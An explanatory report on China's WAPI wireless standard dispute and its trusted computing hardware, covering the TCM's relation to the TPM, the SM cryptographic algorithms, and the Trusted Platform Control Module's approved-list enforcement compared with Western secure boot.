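China next tried to make WAPI an international standard, which would have removed much of the first legal argument against a mandate. In 2004 it submitted WAPI to the joint ISO and IEC committee for networking, while Britain submitted 802.11i. That November, IEEE representatives told the committee that the two were "not mutually exclusive" and could both be options within the Wi-Fi standard (Chaplin, Qi and colleagues, 2005, *Response to ISO/IEC JTC1/SC6*).

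The two sides met again in February 2005 in Sulzbach, near Frankfurt. By then WAPI was no longer on the fast track, a procedure that lets ISO members vote on an existing standard without redrafting it. A revised submission without fast-track status had replaced China's original one, while 802.11i remained on the fast track. Mannion (2005), in *China walks out of wireless LAN security talks*, reported that the delegates argued over the timing of WAPI's withdrawal from the fast track and who had the authority to request it. The Chinese delegates accused ISO of favouring 802.11i and walked out. IEEE 802 (2005), the IEEE committee responsible for network standards, noted that they left before its engineers could present their technical comments on WAPI.

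In October 2005 both proposals entered a five-month fast-track ballot. The IEEE's Wi-Fi working group, IEEE 802.11 (2005), now told national bodies that they could approve at most one, because the two texts made contradictory changes to the same clauses. It complained of thousands of language errors in the WAPI text and pointed out that nobody could build a compatible product without knowing the cipher. It also estimated that about 250,000 new 802.11i devices were entering use every day.

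China released SMS4 in January 2006. Johnston (2006) noted on a cryptography mailing list that the cipher and the rest of WAPI were now available in Chinese. But the ballot closed on 7 March, so voters had about two months to have the cipher examined, and some still complained of undisclosed algorithms. In a post that June, *Chinese WAPI protocol?*, the Berkeley cryptographer Wagner (2006) observed that SMS4 had received far less scrutiny than AES.

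WAPI lost heavily. InformationWeek reported that members voted on each standard separately, with 86% supporting 802.11i and 22% supporting WAPI. China Economic Review's *Wireless standard rejected* reported that eight of ISO's 25 members, or 32%, supported WAPI. Eight votes would be 22% of about 36, so the two reports may have counted different groups of voters.

### Was the ISO process unfair?

China appealed to ISO in April and May 2006, asking it to annul the result and accusing the IEEE of conspiracy, insults, intimidation and threats. The official news agency, Xinhua, gave no details of the alleged acts, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *China Accuses U.S. Group of 'Conspiracy' in Wireless Standards Battle*. ISO dismissed the appeals.

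The milder charge, that the IEEE campaigned against WAPI, is true. IEEE 802.11's *Proposed general comments for NB's on ISO/IEC JTC1 Fast Track ballot* (2006) supplied objections for national bodies to attach to a "no" vote, with "XX" as a placeholder for each country's code. In a separate letter, IEEE 802.11 (2006) asked them to approve 802.11i and reject WAPI. Some ISO members remarked on the intense lobbying.

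The process also favoured the IEEE in less obvious ways. ISO routinely adopted the IEEE's wireless standards, and *ISO rejects China's WAPI wireless security protocol* (Lawson, 2006) cites a member of the Wi-Fi working group as saying that nobody had ever brought in a proposal developed elsewhere. The IEEE wanted Chinese engineers to work through its committees, but many of those met in the United States, and some Chinese participants had trouble getting visas. The IEEE's change of position in 2005 also hurt WAPI by turning a possible agreement to include both methods into a contest.

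China lobbied too, writing to national bodies in December 2005 to rebut the criticisms and again in February 2006. The IEEE had also offered to set up a joint group to bring WAPI into the Wi-Fi standard, with meetings in China and Chinese engineers among its leaders. The two texts did contradict each other, since WAPI's deleted WEP while 802.11i's kept it for older equipment. China argued, reasonably, that keeping a broken method would compromise security. The IEEE replied that deleting it would leave more than 200 million devices outside the standard.

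Losing fast-track status in 2005 delayed WAPI by several months, but it still went to a vote. In their comments, members objected to its closed development process, missing algorithms and incompatibility with existing Wi-Fi. China could have answered the complaint about algorithms much earlier by publishing the cipher. The IEEE's campaign probably lost WAPI some votes but is unlikely to have decided the result.

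### WAPI after the vote

China said before and after the ballot that it would keep using WAPI at home. The week the result came out, 22 companies, including Lenovo, Huawei and the four large telecoms operators, formed a WAPI alliance with government backing. By early 2007 the official policy was only a preference for WAPI in government and government-funded purchases, and it had little effect on the rest of the market.

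In June 2009 the ISO committee invited China to resubmit WAPI, according to an IETF draft. China, South Korea, the Czech Republic, Switzerland and Kenya voted for the new proposal in its first ballot, and it passed over the votes of the United States and Britain. Talks on the objections began in June 2011 and failed. China still argued that Wi-Fi included WEP, although the IEEE had by then declared WEP obsolete. China withdrew the proposal that autumn, and the committee cancelled the project in February 2012.

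WAPI did better in phones. After the original mandate stalled, the ministry that approves phones for sale stopped certifying any with Wi-Fi. In 2009 it began to allow Wi-Fi if the phone also supported WAPI. Apple's first official iPhone in China, launched that year, had no Wi-Fi. By May 2010 the ministry had approved a new model that supported both Wi-Fi and WAPI. This requirement fits poorly with the "technology neutrality" that Zoellick said China had promised, but it did not exclude anyone's Wi-Fi chips, and it caused much less dispute.

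Chinese manufacturers have continued to build WAPI into equipment for offices and public networks. Huawei's *Understanding WLAN Security Policies* lists it alongside WPA2 and the newer WPA3, and H3C's *WLAN Security Configuration Guide* explains how to set it up with certificates or a password. These manuals show that WAPI is still available, but they are not evidence that many customers turn it on. China's operators also had to support WAPI on their networks, but people very rarely use it to connect.

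The 2003 rule would have shut ordinary Wi-Fi out of the Chinese market at a time when China depended on foreign chips, so suppliers could credibly refuse to comply. The 2009 rule only required manufacturers to add WAPI alongside it. The cipher was public by then, and a phone maker could comply and still sell much the same product everywhere. But a wireless standard is useful only when both ends of the link have it turned on. Nearly every access point offered ordinary Wi-Fi, so phone owners had no reason to choose WAPI even when their phones supported it.

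Security chips depend less than WAPI did on what other people have bought. A ministry can put Chinese chips, controlled by Chinese software, in its own servers without waiting for cafés and airports to change their equipment. Compatibility becomes a problem, as it was for WAPI, only when an outside party has to check the chips' certificates. China also makes far more of its own chips than it did in 2004, so a threat by foreign suppliers to leave would carry less weight now. WAPI's cipher, SMS4, was renamed SM4 and later became the standard cipher for China's own security chips.

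## How does China's Trusted Cryptography Module work, and how does it differ from the TPM?

China's Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM) performs the same functions as a TPM but uses Chinese cryptographic algorithms. The first version, from 2007, had its own commands and certificates. The current version, from 2020, closely follows TPM 2.0's commands, so software can now handle many of the differences between the two chips, though it cannot determine whose certificates to accept or whose factories to trust.

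### From Hengzhi to a common standard

By the mid-2000s Lenovo was selling PCs with a Chinese security chip called Hengzhi. It seems to have done much the same job as a TPM, but it did not follow the Trusted Computing Group's specification. As late as September 2006 nobody had published a specification for Hengzhi, so outsiders could not easily write software for it or check its design.

The Chinese encryption regulator then wrote a common specification, which the bibliography of O'Reilly's textbook *Trusted Computing* dates to 2007. According to ECIPE, the regulator began applying its ban on foreign encryption products to TPMs the same year, so Chinese computer makers got a domestic design at about the time they lost access to the foreign chip.

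The regulator, now the State Cryptography Administration, turned the specification into formal standards in 2012. The prefix "GM/T" marks the regulator's own recommended standards, while "GB/T" marks recommended national standards.

| Standard | Subject | Main dates |
|---|---|---|
| GM/T 0011 | The whole platform, including the chip and its software | Issued 2012; revised December 2023, in force June 2024 |
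| GM/T 0012 | The chip's commands | Issued 2012; revised December 2020, in force July 2021 |
| GM/T 0013 | Tests of whether a chip follows the commands | Issued 2012 |
| GM/T 0058 | The software that applications use to reach the chip | Issued May 2018 |
| GB/T 29829 | National counterpart of GM/T 0011 | Issued 2013; revised April 2022, in force November 2022 |

The chipmaker Nationz, Lenovo's parent company and the Chinese army's National University of Defense Technology helped draft the revision of GM/T 0012, the State Cryptography Administration's *Trusted computing interface specification of trusted cryptography module* (2020). A wider group drafted the national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Functionality and interface specification of cryptographic support platform for trusted computing* (2022). It included Huawei, Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and Shenzhou Netcom,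 Microsoft's joint venture with a Chinese state-owned company.

The State Cryptography Administration's *Trusted cryptography module interface compliance* (GM/T 0013, 2012) checks single commands against sample inputs and outputs, and longer sequences with scripts. It leaves security testing to other standards, so a chip that passes is not necessarily secure. The standard also lets a chip in test mode use a fixed endorsement key. Chips with the same endorsement key could impersonate one another, so manufacturers must keep chips that offer only test mode out of real computers.

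### The chip, its software and its roots of trust

The TCM has its own computing resources and a protected store that other parts of the computer can reach only through the standard commands. Work that needs no protection stays on the main processor, in software called the TCM service module. This software hides the chip's more complicated commands from applications and manages its limited resources. The State Cryptography Administration's *TCM service module interface specification* (2018) divides it into three layers:

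- **TSP** provides the functions that an application calls.
- **TCS** provides core services, such as managing the chip, protecting data and keeping the log of measurements.
- **TDDL** passes commands to the chip's driver.

The TPM 1.2 software stack, from the generation before TPM 2.0, has the same three layers with the same abbreviations. The service software standard predates the TCM's new commands by two years, so a developer who follows both standards has to reconcile an older software design with a newer chip.

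GM/T 0011's current edition, the State Cryptography Administration's *Trusted computing functionality and interface specification of cryptographic support platform* (2023), describes three roots of trust:

- **Measurement.** The fixed start-up code begins measured boot by sending the chip a value that identifies the code itself. Its manufacturer vouches for the code.
- **Storage.** The chip's protected memory holds the measurements.
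- **Reporting.** The chip signs selected contents of that memory for an outside party.

The 2012 edition, in Code of China's translation, defined the root of trust for storage as the storage master key and the root of trust for reporting as the endorsement key. The newer edition defines both by their functions, as TPM 2.0 does.

The TCM updates its registers by the same rule as the TPM. The accompanying log must record at least who measured what, the old and new register values, the measurement and the time.

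The 2023 standard also describes how the start-up code can check whether the next program is intact before running it, which plain measured boot does not do. If the code finds damage, the computer reports the problem and follows the policy its owner has set. The TCM only stores and reports results, whereas a separate Chinese design, the Trusted Platform Control Module, can stop the machine.

### The SM algorithms

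The TCM uses three published Chinese algorithms, which Li and Liu describe as competitors to Western ones: SM2 competes with ECDSA on the P-256 curve, SM3 with SHA-256, and SM4 with AES-128.

| Purpose | TCM | TPM 1.2 | TPM 2.0 in a typical PC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | SM2: 256-bit private key, 512-bit public key | RSA, usually with 2,048-bit keys | RSA with 2,048-bit keys; ECDSA with the same key sizes as SM2 |
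| Hashing | SM3: 256-bit digest | SHA-1: 160-bit digest | SHA-256: 256-bit digest |
| Encrypting data | SM4: 128-bit key, 128-bit block | AES optional | AES: 128-bit key or longer, 128-bit block |

TPM 2.0 allows the set of algorithms to vary between devices. According to Dell's *TPM 1.2 vs. 2.0 Features*, a separate profile lists those that a personal computer's TPM must have. Manufacturers can add others, including Chinese algorithms.

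SM2 and ECDSA both rely on elliptic curves. The private key is a number d, and the public key is the point P = dG, where G is a public starting point on the curve.

To sign a message, the chip picks a fresh random number k and computes the point kG, whose first coordinate is x. Let e be the hash of the message together with data about the signer. The signature is the pair (r, s):

r = e + x

s = (k − rd) / (1 + d)

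All of this arithmetic, including the division, is modulo n, the number of points that G generates. The checker knows r, s, e and P but not d or k. It computes:

sG + (r + s)P = [s(1 + d) + rd]G = (k − rd + rd)G = kG

The secret terms cancel, so the checker recovers the point kG. It adds e to that point's first coordinate and accepts the signature if the result equals r.

ECDSA combines the same values differently, with r = x and s = (e + rd) / k. A program that implements only ECDSA will therefore reject a valid SM2 signature, even though the keys are the same length. Adding the SM2 formula to the program solves this, and common libraries such as OpenSSL already include it.

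### How strong are the algorithms?

Researchers have published no practical attack on the full versions of SM2 signatures, SM3 or SM4. By the mid-2010s, cryptographers could produce collisions (two inputs with the same hash) for a version of SM3 cut down to 20 of its 64 steps. They could also recover keys from a version of SM4 cut down to 23 of its 32 rounds, but that took nearly as much work as trying every key. Such results are normal for sound algorithms, but AES and SHA-256 have received more scrutiny, which gives a cautious foreign buyer some reason to prefer them.

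The first TCM had an advantage over TPM 1.2 in hashing. TPM 1.2 depended on SHA-1, which a team led by the Chinese cryptographer Wang Xiaoyun showed in 2005 to be weaker than intended. Wang later helped design SM3. In 2017 other researchers produced a SHA-1 collision. But China published SM2 and SM3 only in 2010, so outsiders had to wait three years after the first TCM specification to examine them.

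The known flaws in SM2 are in its key exchange, a procedure by which two parties agree on a shared secret. Zhang and Zhao (2019), in *A Comprehensive Formal Security Analysis and Revision of the Two-Phase Key Exchange*, studied the three key exchange protocols that TPM 2.0 can support, including SM2's. Researchers had already found vulnerabilities in all three, but Zhang and Zhao thought a TPM's protection of its keys could mitigate them. They also proposed a revision of the key exchange. Attestation uses SM2 signatures, so these flaws do not affect it directly.

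The random number k is a more serious concern. Rearranging the equation for s gives:

d = (k − s) / (r + s)

Anyone who can predict k for a single signature can therefore calculate the private key. ECDSA has the same weakness, which is why a generator like Dual_EC_DRBG would be so damaging inside a security chip. According to Li and Liu, the Chinese evaluation ran 15 tests on a chip's random numbers. Statistical tests can catch a faulty generator, but they cannot rule out one whose designer can predict its output.

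China's SM2 standard recommends constants to define the curve without showing how anyone chose them, which raises a similar question. The American P-256 curve is only a little better, because nobody has explained the starting number that its constants come from. No one has shown a weakness in either curve, but a government that distrusts the other side's cryptographers could object to either one.

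Even if an algorithm is good, an attacker may be able to work out its key by measuring how much power the chip draws during a calculation. Li and Liu reported that in 2015 China only recommended protection against this for chips at its second security level, and tested that protection under a draft standard.

### Attestation in the first generation

Suppose a bank wants a server to prove which software it started. The first TCM handled this much as TPM 1.2 did, but with different commands. The names in the middle column come from ISO/IEC (2009), the international edition of the TPM 1.2 command set.

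| Step | TPM 1.2 | First TCM |
|---|---|---|
| Record each measurement | TPM_Extend, with SHA-1 | TCM_Extend, with SM3 |
| Open an authorised session | TPM_OIAP, TPM_OSAP or TPM_DSAP | TCM_APCreate |
| Create a signing key for reports | TPM_MakeIdentity, with RSA | TCM_MakeIdentity, with SM2 |
| Obtain certificates | One, for the signing key | One for the signing key, and another for a separate encryption key |
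| Sign the registers | TPM_Quote or TPM_Quote2 | TCM_Quote |

The chip must verify that whoever gives a command is entitled to use the key. Both designs use a secret shared by the user and the chip. The user attaches a keyed hash of the command, which only someone with the secret could compute, and does not send the secret itself. The chip repeats the calculation and rejects the command if the results differ.

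TPM 1.2 has several kinds of authorization session. *Intro TPM*, a set of university course notes, describes the two basic kinds as OIAP sessions, which can work with any object in the chip but only for certain commands, and OSAP sessions, which are each tied to one object. The TCM has a single command for opening sessions, so a program written for TPM 1.2 would fail when it tried to open one, even if someone renamed every command.

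Certificates were the other large difference. A TPM 1.2 owner obtained a certificate for the attestation identity key, which signs reports. A TCM owner obtained one for the equivalent platform identity key, and could obtain another for a platform encryption key. This follows a common practice in China's certificate systems of using separate certificates for signing and encryption.

The 2012 edition of GM/T 0011 includes a function for importing the platform encryption key, so someone outside the chip can generate it. In China's two-certificate systems, a key management centre usually generates the encryption key and keeps a copy, which lets it recover data if the user loses the key. The centre could also use its copy to read data encrypted with that key, but not to forge an attestation report, because the chip creates the signing key internally.

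### How closely does the 2020 interface follow TPM 2.0?

The revision of GM/T 0012 replaced most of the original text. According to its foreword, the new chapter on commands refers to part 3 of the 2015 international standard for TPM 2.0, and the appendix on data structures refers to part 2. The contents suggest that the chapter and appendix are close to copies of those parts.

The State Cryptography Administration (2020) arranges the TCM's commands in 20 groups, from start-up to permanent storage. The Trusted Computing Group's text for TPM 2.0 has 23 groups. Twenty of them match the TCM's in subject and order, and the other three cover command auditing, firmware upgrades and clocks. Commands in the 2020 TCM text begin with "TCM2_", where TPM 2.0's begin with "TPM2_".

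The TCM resembles TPM 2.0 even in small details. Both chips can start in three ways, depending on whether the computer saved the chip's state before shutting down. The Chinese text also uses TPM 2.0's names for two internal switches, phEnable and phEnableNV.

Attestation now works almost the same way in both chips. Like the TPM, the TCM uses a marker to guard against forged reports, keeps separate keys for attestation, and can prove to a certificate authority that a new key is inside the chip.

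The TCM also has TPM 2.0's more flexible authorisation. According to the Trusted Computing Group, a TPM 2.0 user can present a password or a keyed hash, or satisfy a policy that combines several conditions. A disk key, for example, might require both a password and a particular register value. If a register changes after the chip has checked it but before the user has finished, the TCM returns an error and the user must restart the policy check. TPM 2.0 has an error code of the same name.

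Hygon, a Chinese processor maker, builds a TCM into its processors as firmware. The driver in *linux: tcm: add Hygon TCM2 driver*, posted by a developer using the name chench00, registers this TCM as a TPM 2.0 device with the part of Linux that handles TPMs. That part of Linux sends commands in TPM 2.0's binary format, so the driver can work only if Hygon's TCM accepts those commands, or at least the ones that Linux itself needs.

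The main driver file in openEuler, a Chinese version of Linux, has 243 lines. Li's *drivers: TCM: add GMJS(Nationz Tech) TCM driver* added 1,970 lines in a separate part of the system to support a first-generation Nationz chip. The comparison is rough, because the Nationz driver also manages the connection to a separate chip, but it fits the other evidence that the new interface made the TCM much easier to support.

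The TCM does not match the TPM in every respect. An application that requests an RSA key or a SHA-256 hash from a TCM may get an error, because the Chinese standard requires neither. The TCM standard also follows the 2015 edition of TPM 2.0, which the Trusted Computing Group has since revised. The 2023 edition of GM/T 0011 has no counterpart to the quantum-resistant algorithms that the group added in March 2026. A large quantum computer could break SM2 as well as RSA and ECDSA, so China will eventually need to replace SM2. If China chooses its own replacement, the two chips will differ in one more algorithm.

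### Which differences can software bridge?

The answer depends on the layer at which the chips differ.

| Layer | Current difference | Can software bridge it? |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | The TCM requires SM2, SM3 and SM4 | Mostly: the checker can add them, but needs new reference values |
| Command interface | Small for current chips, large for the first generation | Yes |
| Certificate issuer | Each side may reject the other's issuers | No |
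| Design and manufacture | Different companies design chips and load keys | No |

Even after a checker adds support for SM2 and SM3, its list of approved programs may contain only SHA-256 hashes. A SHA-256 hash can't be converted into an SM3 hash of the same file, so somebody has to hash the original file again. This is easy for open-source software but may require the manufacturer's help for firmware.

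A program also cannot convert a signed TCM report into a TPM report, because changing even one bit would invalidate the signature. It could only verify the TCM report and issue a new statement signed with its own key.

Current TCMs need little command translation, but first-generation chips need their own drivers and a layer that maps sessions and key types between the TCM and TPM designs.

Certificates pose few technical problems today. The TCM standards use a Chinese certificate format, GB/T 20518, which follows the international X.509 format, so a foreign program with SM2 support should be able to read the certificates. The 2023 standard requires a "trusted party" to sign the endorsement key's certificate before anyone uses the computer, and a foreign verifier would have to accept that party as an issuer.

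Choosing a TPM over a TCM does not always change which manufacturer a user must trust. Hygon, which based its early processors on a design licensed from the American company AMD, offers both modules as firmware on the same internal security processor. In *linux: tpm: add Hygon TPM2 driver*, chench00 describes the TPM as fully compatible with TPM 2.0's commands. A foreign bank that distrusts Hygon would gain no protection by asking for a TPM report instead of a TCM report, because the same chip produces both.

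## What does the Trusted Platform Control Module do that a TPM does not?

A Trusted Platform Control Module (TPCM) can stop a computer from running software that is not on an approved list, whereas a TPM only records what runs and reports it. The TPCM starts before the main processor, checks the start-up firmware from outside, and keeps checking the computer while it is in use. These functions require much more control over the computer than a TPM has, so an attacker who took over a TPCM could do more damage.

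### The complaint that a TPM is passive

Much of the thinking behind the TPCM comes from Shen Changxiang, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. According to Beijing University of Technology, his team's work led to a series of national standards, and the team set up a demonstration centre under the leadership of the Ministry of Public Security. That ministry runs the Multi-Level Protection Scheme, whose higher grades call for checks on programs as they run.

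*The Strategy of TC 3.0* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) divides the history of trusted computing into three stages. Trusted Computing 1.0 made computers more reliable through fault-finding and backup. Trusted Computing 2.0 arrived with the TPM, which Shen and colleagues criticise as a chip added to a computer whose basic design takes no account of security. Trusted Computing 3.0 is their own programme, in which a separate protective system runs alongside the ordinary computer and can act without human help. The Trusted Computing Group is still revising the TPM, although the numbering makes it sound obsolete.

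Dong, Ding and colleagues (2020) argue in *Design and Implementation of TPM/TCM with Active Trust Based on TEE* that a TPM or TCM acts only when the main processor calls it. It therefore cannot ensure that the first code to run at power-on is sound, or inspect a program altered after it has loaded. They add that makers use cheap chips for these modules, which makes them slow, and that the chips are hard to update.

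The complaint is accurate about the chip but less accurate about the computers that contain it. A TPM can withhold a disk key when the measurements are wrong, which leaves the computer unable to read its disk. Linux can also keep sending measurements to the TPM after start-up, and *Integrity Verification of Distributed Nodes in Critical Infrastructures* (2022) describes how a remote verifier can use them to check a machine at regular intervals. But in both cases software on the main processor has to supply the measurements, and an intruder who controls that software can supply false ones.

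### What "active immunity" means

Shen and colleagues call their design "active immunity" and compare it to the human immune system, which tells "self" from "non-self". In engineering terms, this is an approved list, plus a separate checker that can stop whatever is not on it. "Self" is any program whose hash matches a reference value on the list, and "non-self" is everything else. If m is the hash of a program and r is the reference value, the two chips handle it like this:

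- **TPM:** add m to the register and continue.
- **TPCM:** continue if m = r; otherwise, do what the policy says.

An ordinary virus scanner looks for programs already known to be harmful. An approved list has the advantage of blocking even a brand-new virus, because nobody has approved it. Unlike an immune system, however, the list does not learn to recognise new infections and changes only when an administrator updates it.

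Shen and colleagues also promise too much when they say that attackers will be unable to get in, change the system or paralyse its services. Checking programs against an approved list cannot guarantee this, because an attacker can exploit a bug in a program whose hash is correct.

### How the TPCM works, step by step

The main specification is the State Administration for Market Regulation's *GB/T 40650-2021* (2021), a recommended national standard that took effect in May 2022. Beijing University of Technology, Alibaba, the server maker Inspur and the processor maker Zhaoxin were among its drafters. The standard divides a machine into a computing component, which does the user's work, and a protection component, which contains the TPCM. Chinese engineers call this a dual-system architecture.

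A newer industry standard applies the design to servers. The Zhongguancun Trusted Computing Industry Alliance's *Technical Specification for TPCM Based on BMC* (2025) sets out this order of events:

1. The TPCM powers on. The national standard requires it to be the first component in the machine to execute anything.
2. It checks the protection component, starting with its own firmware and ending with the trusted software base, the software that interprets the policy.
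3. It checks the BIOS, the main processor's start-up firmware, before the processor runs.
4. The main processor starts. A small agent program inside the BIOS hashes the bootloader and sends the hash to the TPCM, which replies with a pass or a fail. An agent inside the bootloader then does the same for the kernel.
5. Once the operating system is running, another agent sends data about applications and the kernel, and the trusted software base compares it with the approved values.
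6. If any check fails, the TPCM applies the policy.

The two components can restart separately, and each restart triggers new checks. The protection component can access all of the computing component's resources, including its memory and firmware, but the computing component can only exchange messages with the protection component over a secure channel.

The TPCM starts each check, gathers the data, stores the policy and carries out the response, but it uses a TCM for cryptography, including hashing, signing and protected storage. A computer with a TPCM therefore still needs a TCM, and a remote party verifying the computer's state still depends on the TCM's keys and certificates.

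The national standard also defines a disabled state, in which the module accepts only status queries and the command to switch it back on, so a computer may contain a TPCM that nobody is using.

### An example: Huawei's Kunpeng servers

Huawei builds a TPCM into the baseboard management controller of servers that use its Kunpeng processors. The controller is a small computer on the server's main board, with its own processor and power supply, that administrators use to monitor the server and switch it on or off remotely. It always starts before the rest of the server, so it suits a module that has to run first.

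Huawei's *Kunpeng Trusted Computing Architecture* describes a controller with separate cores for security and ordinary management. The security core starts first, then the management core, then the main processor. The code that begins the measurements is fixed in the controller, and a dedicated TCM chip supplies the Chinese algorithms.

According to Huawei's *Trusted Computing 3.0*, the controller usually runs for hundreds of milliseconds before the main processor gets power, and an intruder could use that time to tamper with the firmware. On a Kunpeng server, the security core closes this gap by checking the controller's software before the controller can access anything else.

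While the server is running, the agent in the operating system reports to the controller. The TPCM acts if it finds an unapproved component, a program that is missing from the approved list, or behaviour that breaks the policy. Huawei names four responses:

| Response | Effect | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a process | Ends one running program | One service fails |
| Block a module | Keeps a driver or similar component out of the kernel | A device or feature does not work |
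| Disable processor cores | Takes the affected cores out of use | The server slows down |
| Force a restart | Clears the memory and repeats every start-up check | The whole server is offline for a time |

A forced restart is the most dependable of these because the controller can reset the server without relying on the operating system. Stopping a single process probably requires the operating system, which might not carry out the command if an intruder controls it.

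Any approved list can cause false alarms. If an administrator installs a legitimate update before adding its hash to the list, the TPCM will treat the update as an intrusion. A TPM would record the same update and let it run, and someone could resolve the mismatch later. In a power station or a hospital, an unnecessary restart could do more harm than the intrusion it was meant to prevent, so an operator might sensibly set the policy to only raise an alarm.

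### Cards, processor cores and solid-state drives

Manufacturers can supply a TPCM as a plug-in card, a separate chip or a circuit inside a larger chip, according to openEuler's *Trusted Platform Control Module*. A card can go into an existing design, but it takes up an expansion slot, and the main board has to let it run before the processor. In *TeTPCM*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) say that the need to modify hardware has greatly limited the use of trusted computing, and they propose building the module from security features that Chinese processors already have.

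The Chinese processor designer Phytium already sells a TPCM version of its FT-2000/4 chip. Its white paper *从端到云* (2020) recommends reserving one of the chip's four cores for the TPCM and its software and leaving three for the user. The two sides have separate memory and storage and communicate through a shared area of memory. Phytium also offers a TPM 2.0 version for customers who care more about speed. In that version, the cores switch into a protected mode to perform a security function and then switch back.

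A core reserved for checks can run them continuously without interrupting the operating system. Dong and colleagues explain that a protected mode normally takes turns with the operating system on the same processor. If a long check takes up too much of the processor's time, the operating system may miss urgent signals from its devices.

This takes up a quarter of the chip's cores, but the loss of speed depends on the work. A program that uses all four cores could lose up to a quarter of its speed, while one that uses a single core might lose almost nothing. Huawei says its design avoids using the main processor's resources, but the agent in the operating system must take some processor time, and Huawei gives no measured figure. Huawei also says the design adds no hardware cost because every server needs a controller anyway, but that can't include the cost of the dedicated TCM chip.

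A 2004 experiment at the University of Maryland suggests that a separate card can check a computer without slowing it much. Researchers built Copilot, a plug-in card that read a Linux computer's memory and looked for changes to the kernel. It found 12 real hacking tools, each within 30 seconds of installation, and slowed the computer by less than 1%. But Copilot checked only the kernel, and a TPCM that also checks every application would have more to do.

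Building the module into the processor also weakens the claim that it starts "before the processor". In Phytium's chip, the first code to run comes from read-only memory inside the main processor. That is still a sound place to start, but the protective system and the computer it protects depend on the same chip and the same designer.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Research and implementation of key technologies of TPCM based on secure SSD*, put the module in a solid-state drive instead. The drive's controller has its own SM2, SM3 and SM4 circuits, and accompanying software checks the main board, BIOS, peripherals and network address. This is cheap and easy to install. But an ordinary drive cannot keep the processor from starting, so this version probably cannot match the strict startup order of Huawei's design. It could still block access to the data on the drive.

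### What does it catch that a TPM misses?

The TPCM's clearest advantage over a TPM is in checking the first firmware. In measured boot, the first piece of code has to measure itself, and *TPMSpy* (Lacko and Švenda, 2026) notes that the system implicitly trusts it to do so reliably. Manufacturers often put this code in memory that nobody can rewrite. Where they do not, an intruder who replaces it can send the TPM the hashes of the original firmware, and every later report will look normal. A TPCM reads the firmware from outside before any of it runs, so altered code cannot supply its own measurements.

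The Trusted Platform Control Module can also catch changes made after start-up. The Linux kernel keeps a table with the address of the routine for each service that programs can request, such as listing the files in a folder. An intruder can replace one address so that the request runs the intruder's code, which then hides certain files. No program has restarted, so the TPM's record of the start-up still shows no tampering. Repeated checks of the table would expose the change.

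Hygon has built a check of this kind. openEuler's *Support Trusted computing(TC) feature for hygon CPU* lists a TPCM and a separate proprietary module for measuring running software among the functions inside Hygon's processors. A kernel patch by chench00, in *crypto*, uses the proprietary module to guard the table of services and a similar table that sets how the processor responds to signals from devices.

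After the BIOS check, however, the TPCM depends heavily on software running on the computer it is checking. In the sample message format in the alliance's standard, an agent sends a program's type, hash and version number, but not the program itself. The TPCM can compare the hash with its list, but it cannot determine from the message whether the hash belongs to the program that is about to run.

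Relying on the agent's hashes is reasonable during start-up. The TPCM has already checked the BIOS, so the agent inside the BIOS should send the true hash of the bootloader, and the same reasoning applies to the kernel. It is less convincing once the computer is in use, because an intruder who takes over the running kernel may be able to make the agent send the old, healthy values. The standard deals with this partly by having the trusted software base check the agent as well.

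The TPCM's direct access to memory offers a better defence, because the module could read the kernel for itself. However, processors use tables to translate the addresses in a program into physical locations, and an intruder who changes those tables can make the processor run an altered copy of the kernel while the module inspects the untouched original. The design still makes an intruder's work considerably harder, but its checks on running software are less trustworthy than its check of the BIOS.

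### What if someone compromises the module?

A TPCM and a TPM are both roots of trust. *EMBRAVE* (2025) explains that people have to trust such an element because they cannot detect its misbehaviour while it runs. An attacker who controls either module can forge reports and steal the keys it holds, but one who controls a TPCM could also read the computer's memory, shut down chosen programs and approve malicious ones.

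The one-way access would then protect the attacker, because security software on the main processor could not inspect the module. Reinstalling the operating system would not remove the attacker either.

Other separate systems with deep access to the main computer have had serious flaws. In 2019 researchers disclosed that widely used management controllers from the Taiwanese company ASPEED could let software on the main processor read and write the controller's memory, which is access that a TPCM must prevent. In 2017 researchers found flaws in Intel's Management Engine, a separate processor built into most Intel computers, that let an attacker run code inside it.

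Huawei's separate security core is a sensible precaution. Attackers are most likely to get in through the management software, because it is large and accessible over a network, but they would still have to break into the security core. The alliance's standard requires a separate core and separate hardware resources. Huawei says its design has earned a certificate at the highest security level in the Trusted Computing 3.0 framework. A foreign buyer may want other evidence, since Huawei helped draft the standard and the framework comes from the same alliance.

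### Who writes the policy?

The policy and the reference values come from a trusted management centre, a program that controls many computers from one place. Under the alliance's standard, the centre sets policies, distributes them and assesses the state of each computer. The operator of the computers would normally run the centre, so a bank, for example, would decide what may run on its own servers. The standard does not give the government a direct connection to the module.

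The operator still depends on its suppliers. According to openEuler, a third-party vendor provides the management centre, and the agent in its operating system comes from the company HTTC. HTTC, known in Chinese as Kexin Huatai (可信华泰), helped draft both the national standard and the alliance's. A supplier that could send updates to the management centre, or that kept a copy of its credentials, could change what thousands of machines can run. A government could also order a supplier or an operator to change the list. The same risk applies to any system that controls software centrally, including those sold by American companies.

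A remote party will also find it harder to rely on enforcement than on a report. A foreign bank that receives a signed list of what a server has run can compare the list with its own rules. If the bank is told only that the server's TPCM found no violations, it needs to know which policy the module applied, who can change that policy, and whether anyone has switched the module off. A TPCM could help keep a machine in an agreed state between reports, but a foreign party would still need the reports.

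### How does it compare with Western hardware?

Chinese descriptions usually compare the TPCM with a TPM. This comparison favors the TPCM because Western computers also have other components that can refuse to run altered software.

Secure boot is the most common way to stop a computer from starting unauthorized software. Huawei's *Trusted Computing Framework* explains that it authenticates each layer of software. Each program checks the signature on the next one and refuses to start it if the signature is wrong. In the usual PC version, the firmware makes these checks, so an intruder who replaces the firmware could skip them. Many newer processors therefore check the firmware's signature in hardware first.

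Some Western servers go further and use a separate chip. TianoCore's *Looking Forward* gives the example of Project Cerberus, which Microsoft contributed to the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs. Cerberus sits between the processor and the memory that holds its firmware. It checks the firmware before letting the processor start, then blocks unauthorised changes while the server runs. Google's Titan chip also checks a server's firmware before the main processor starts.

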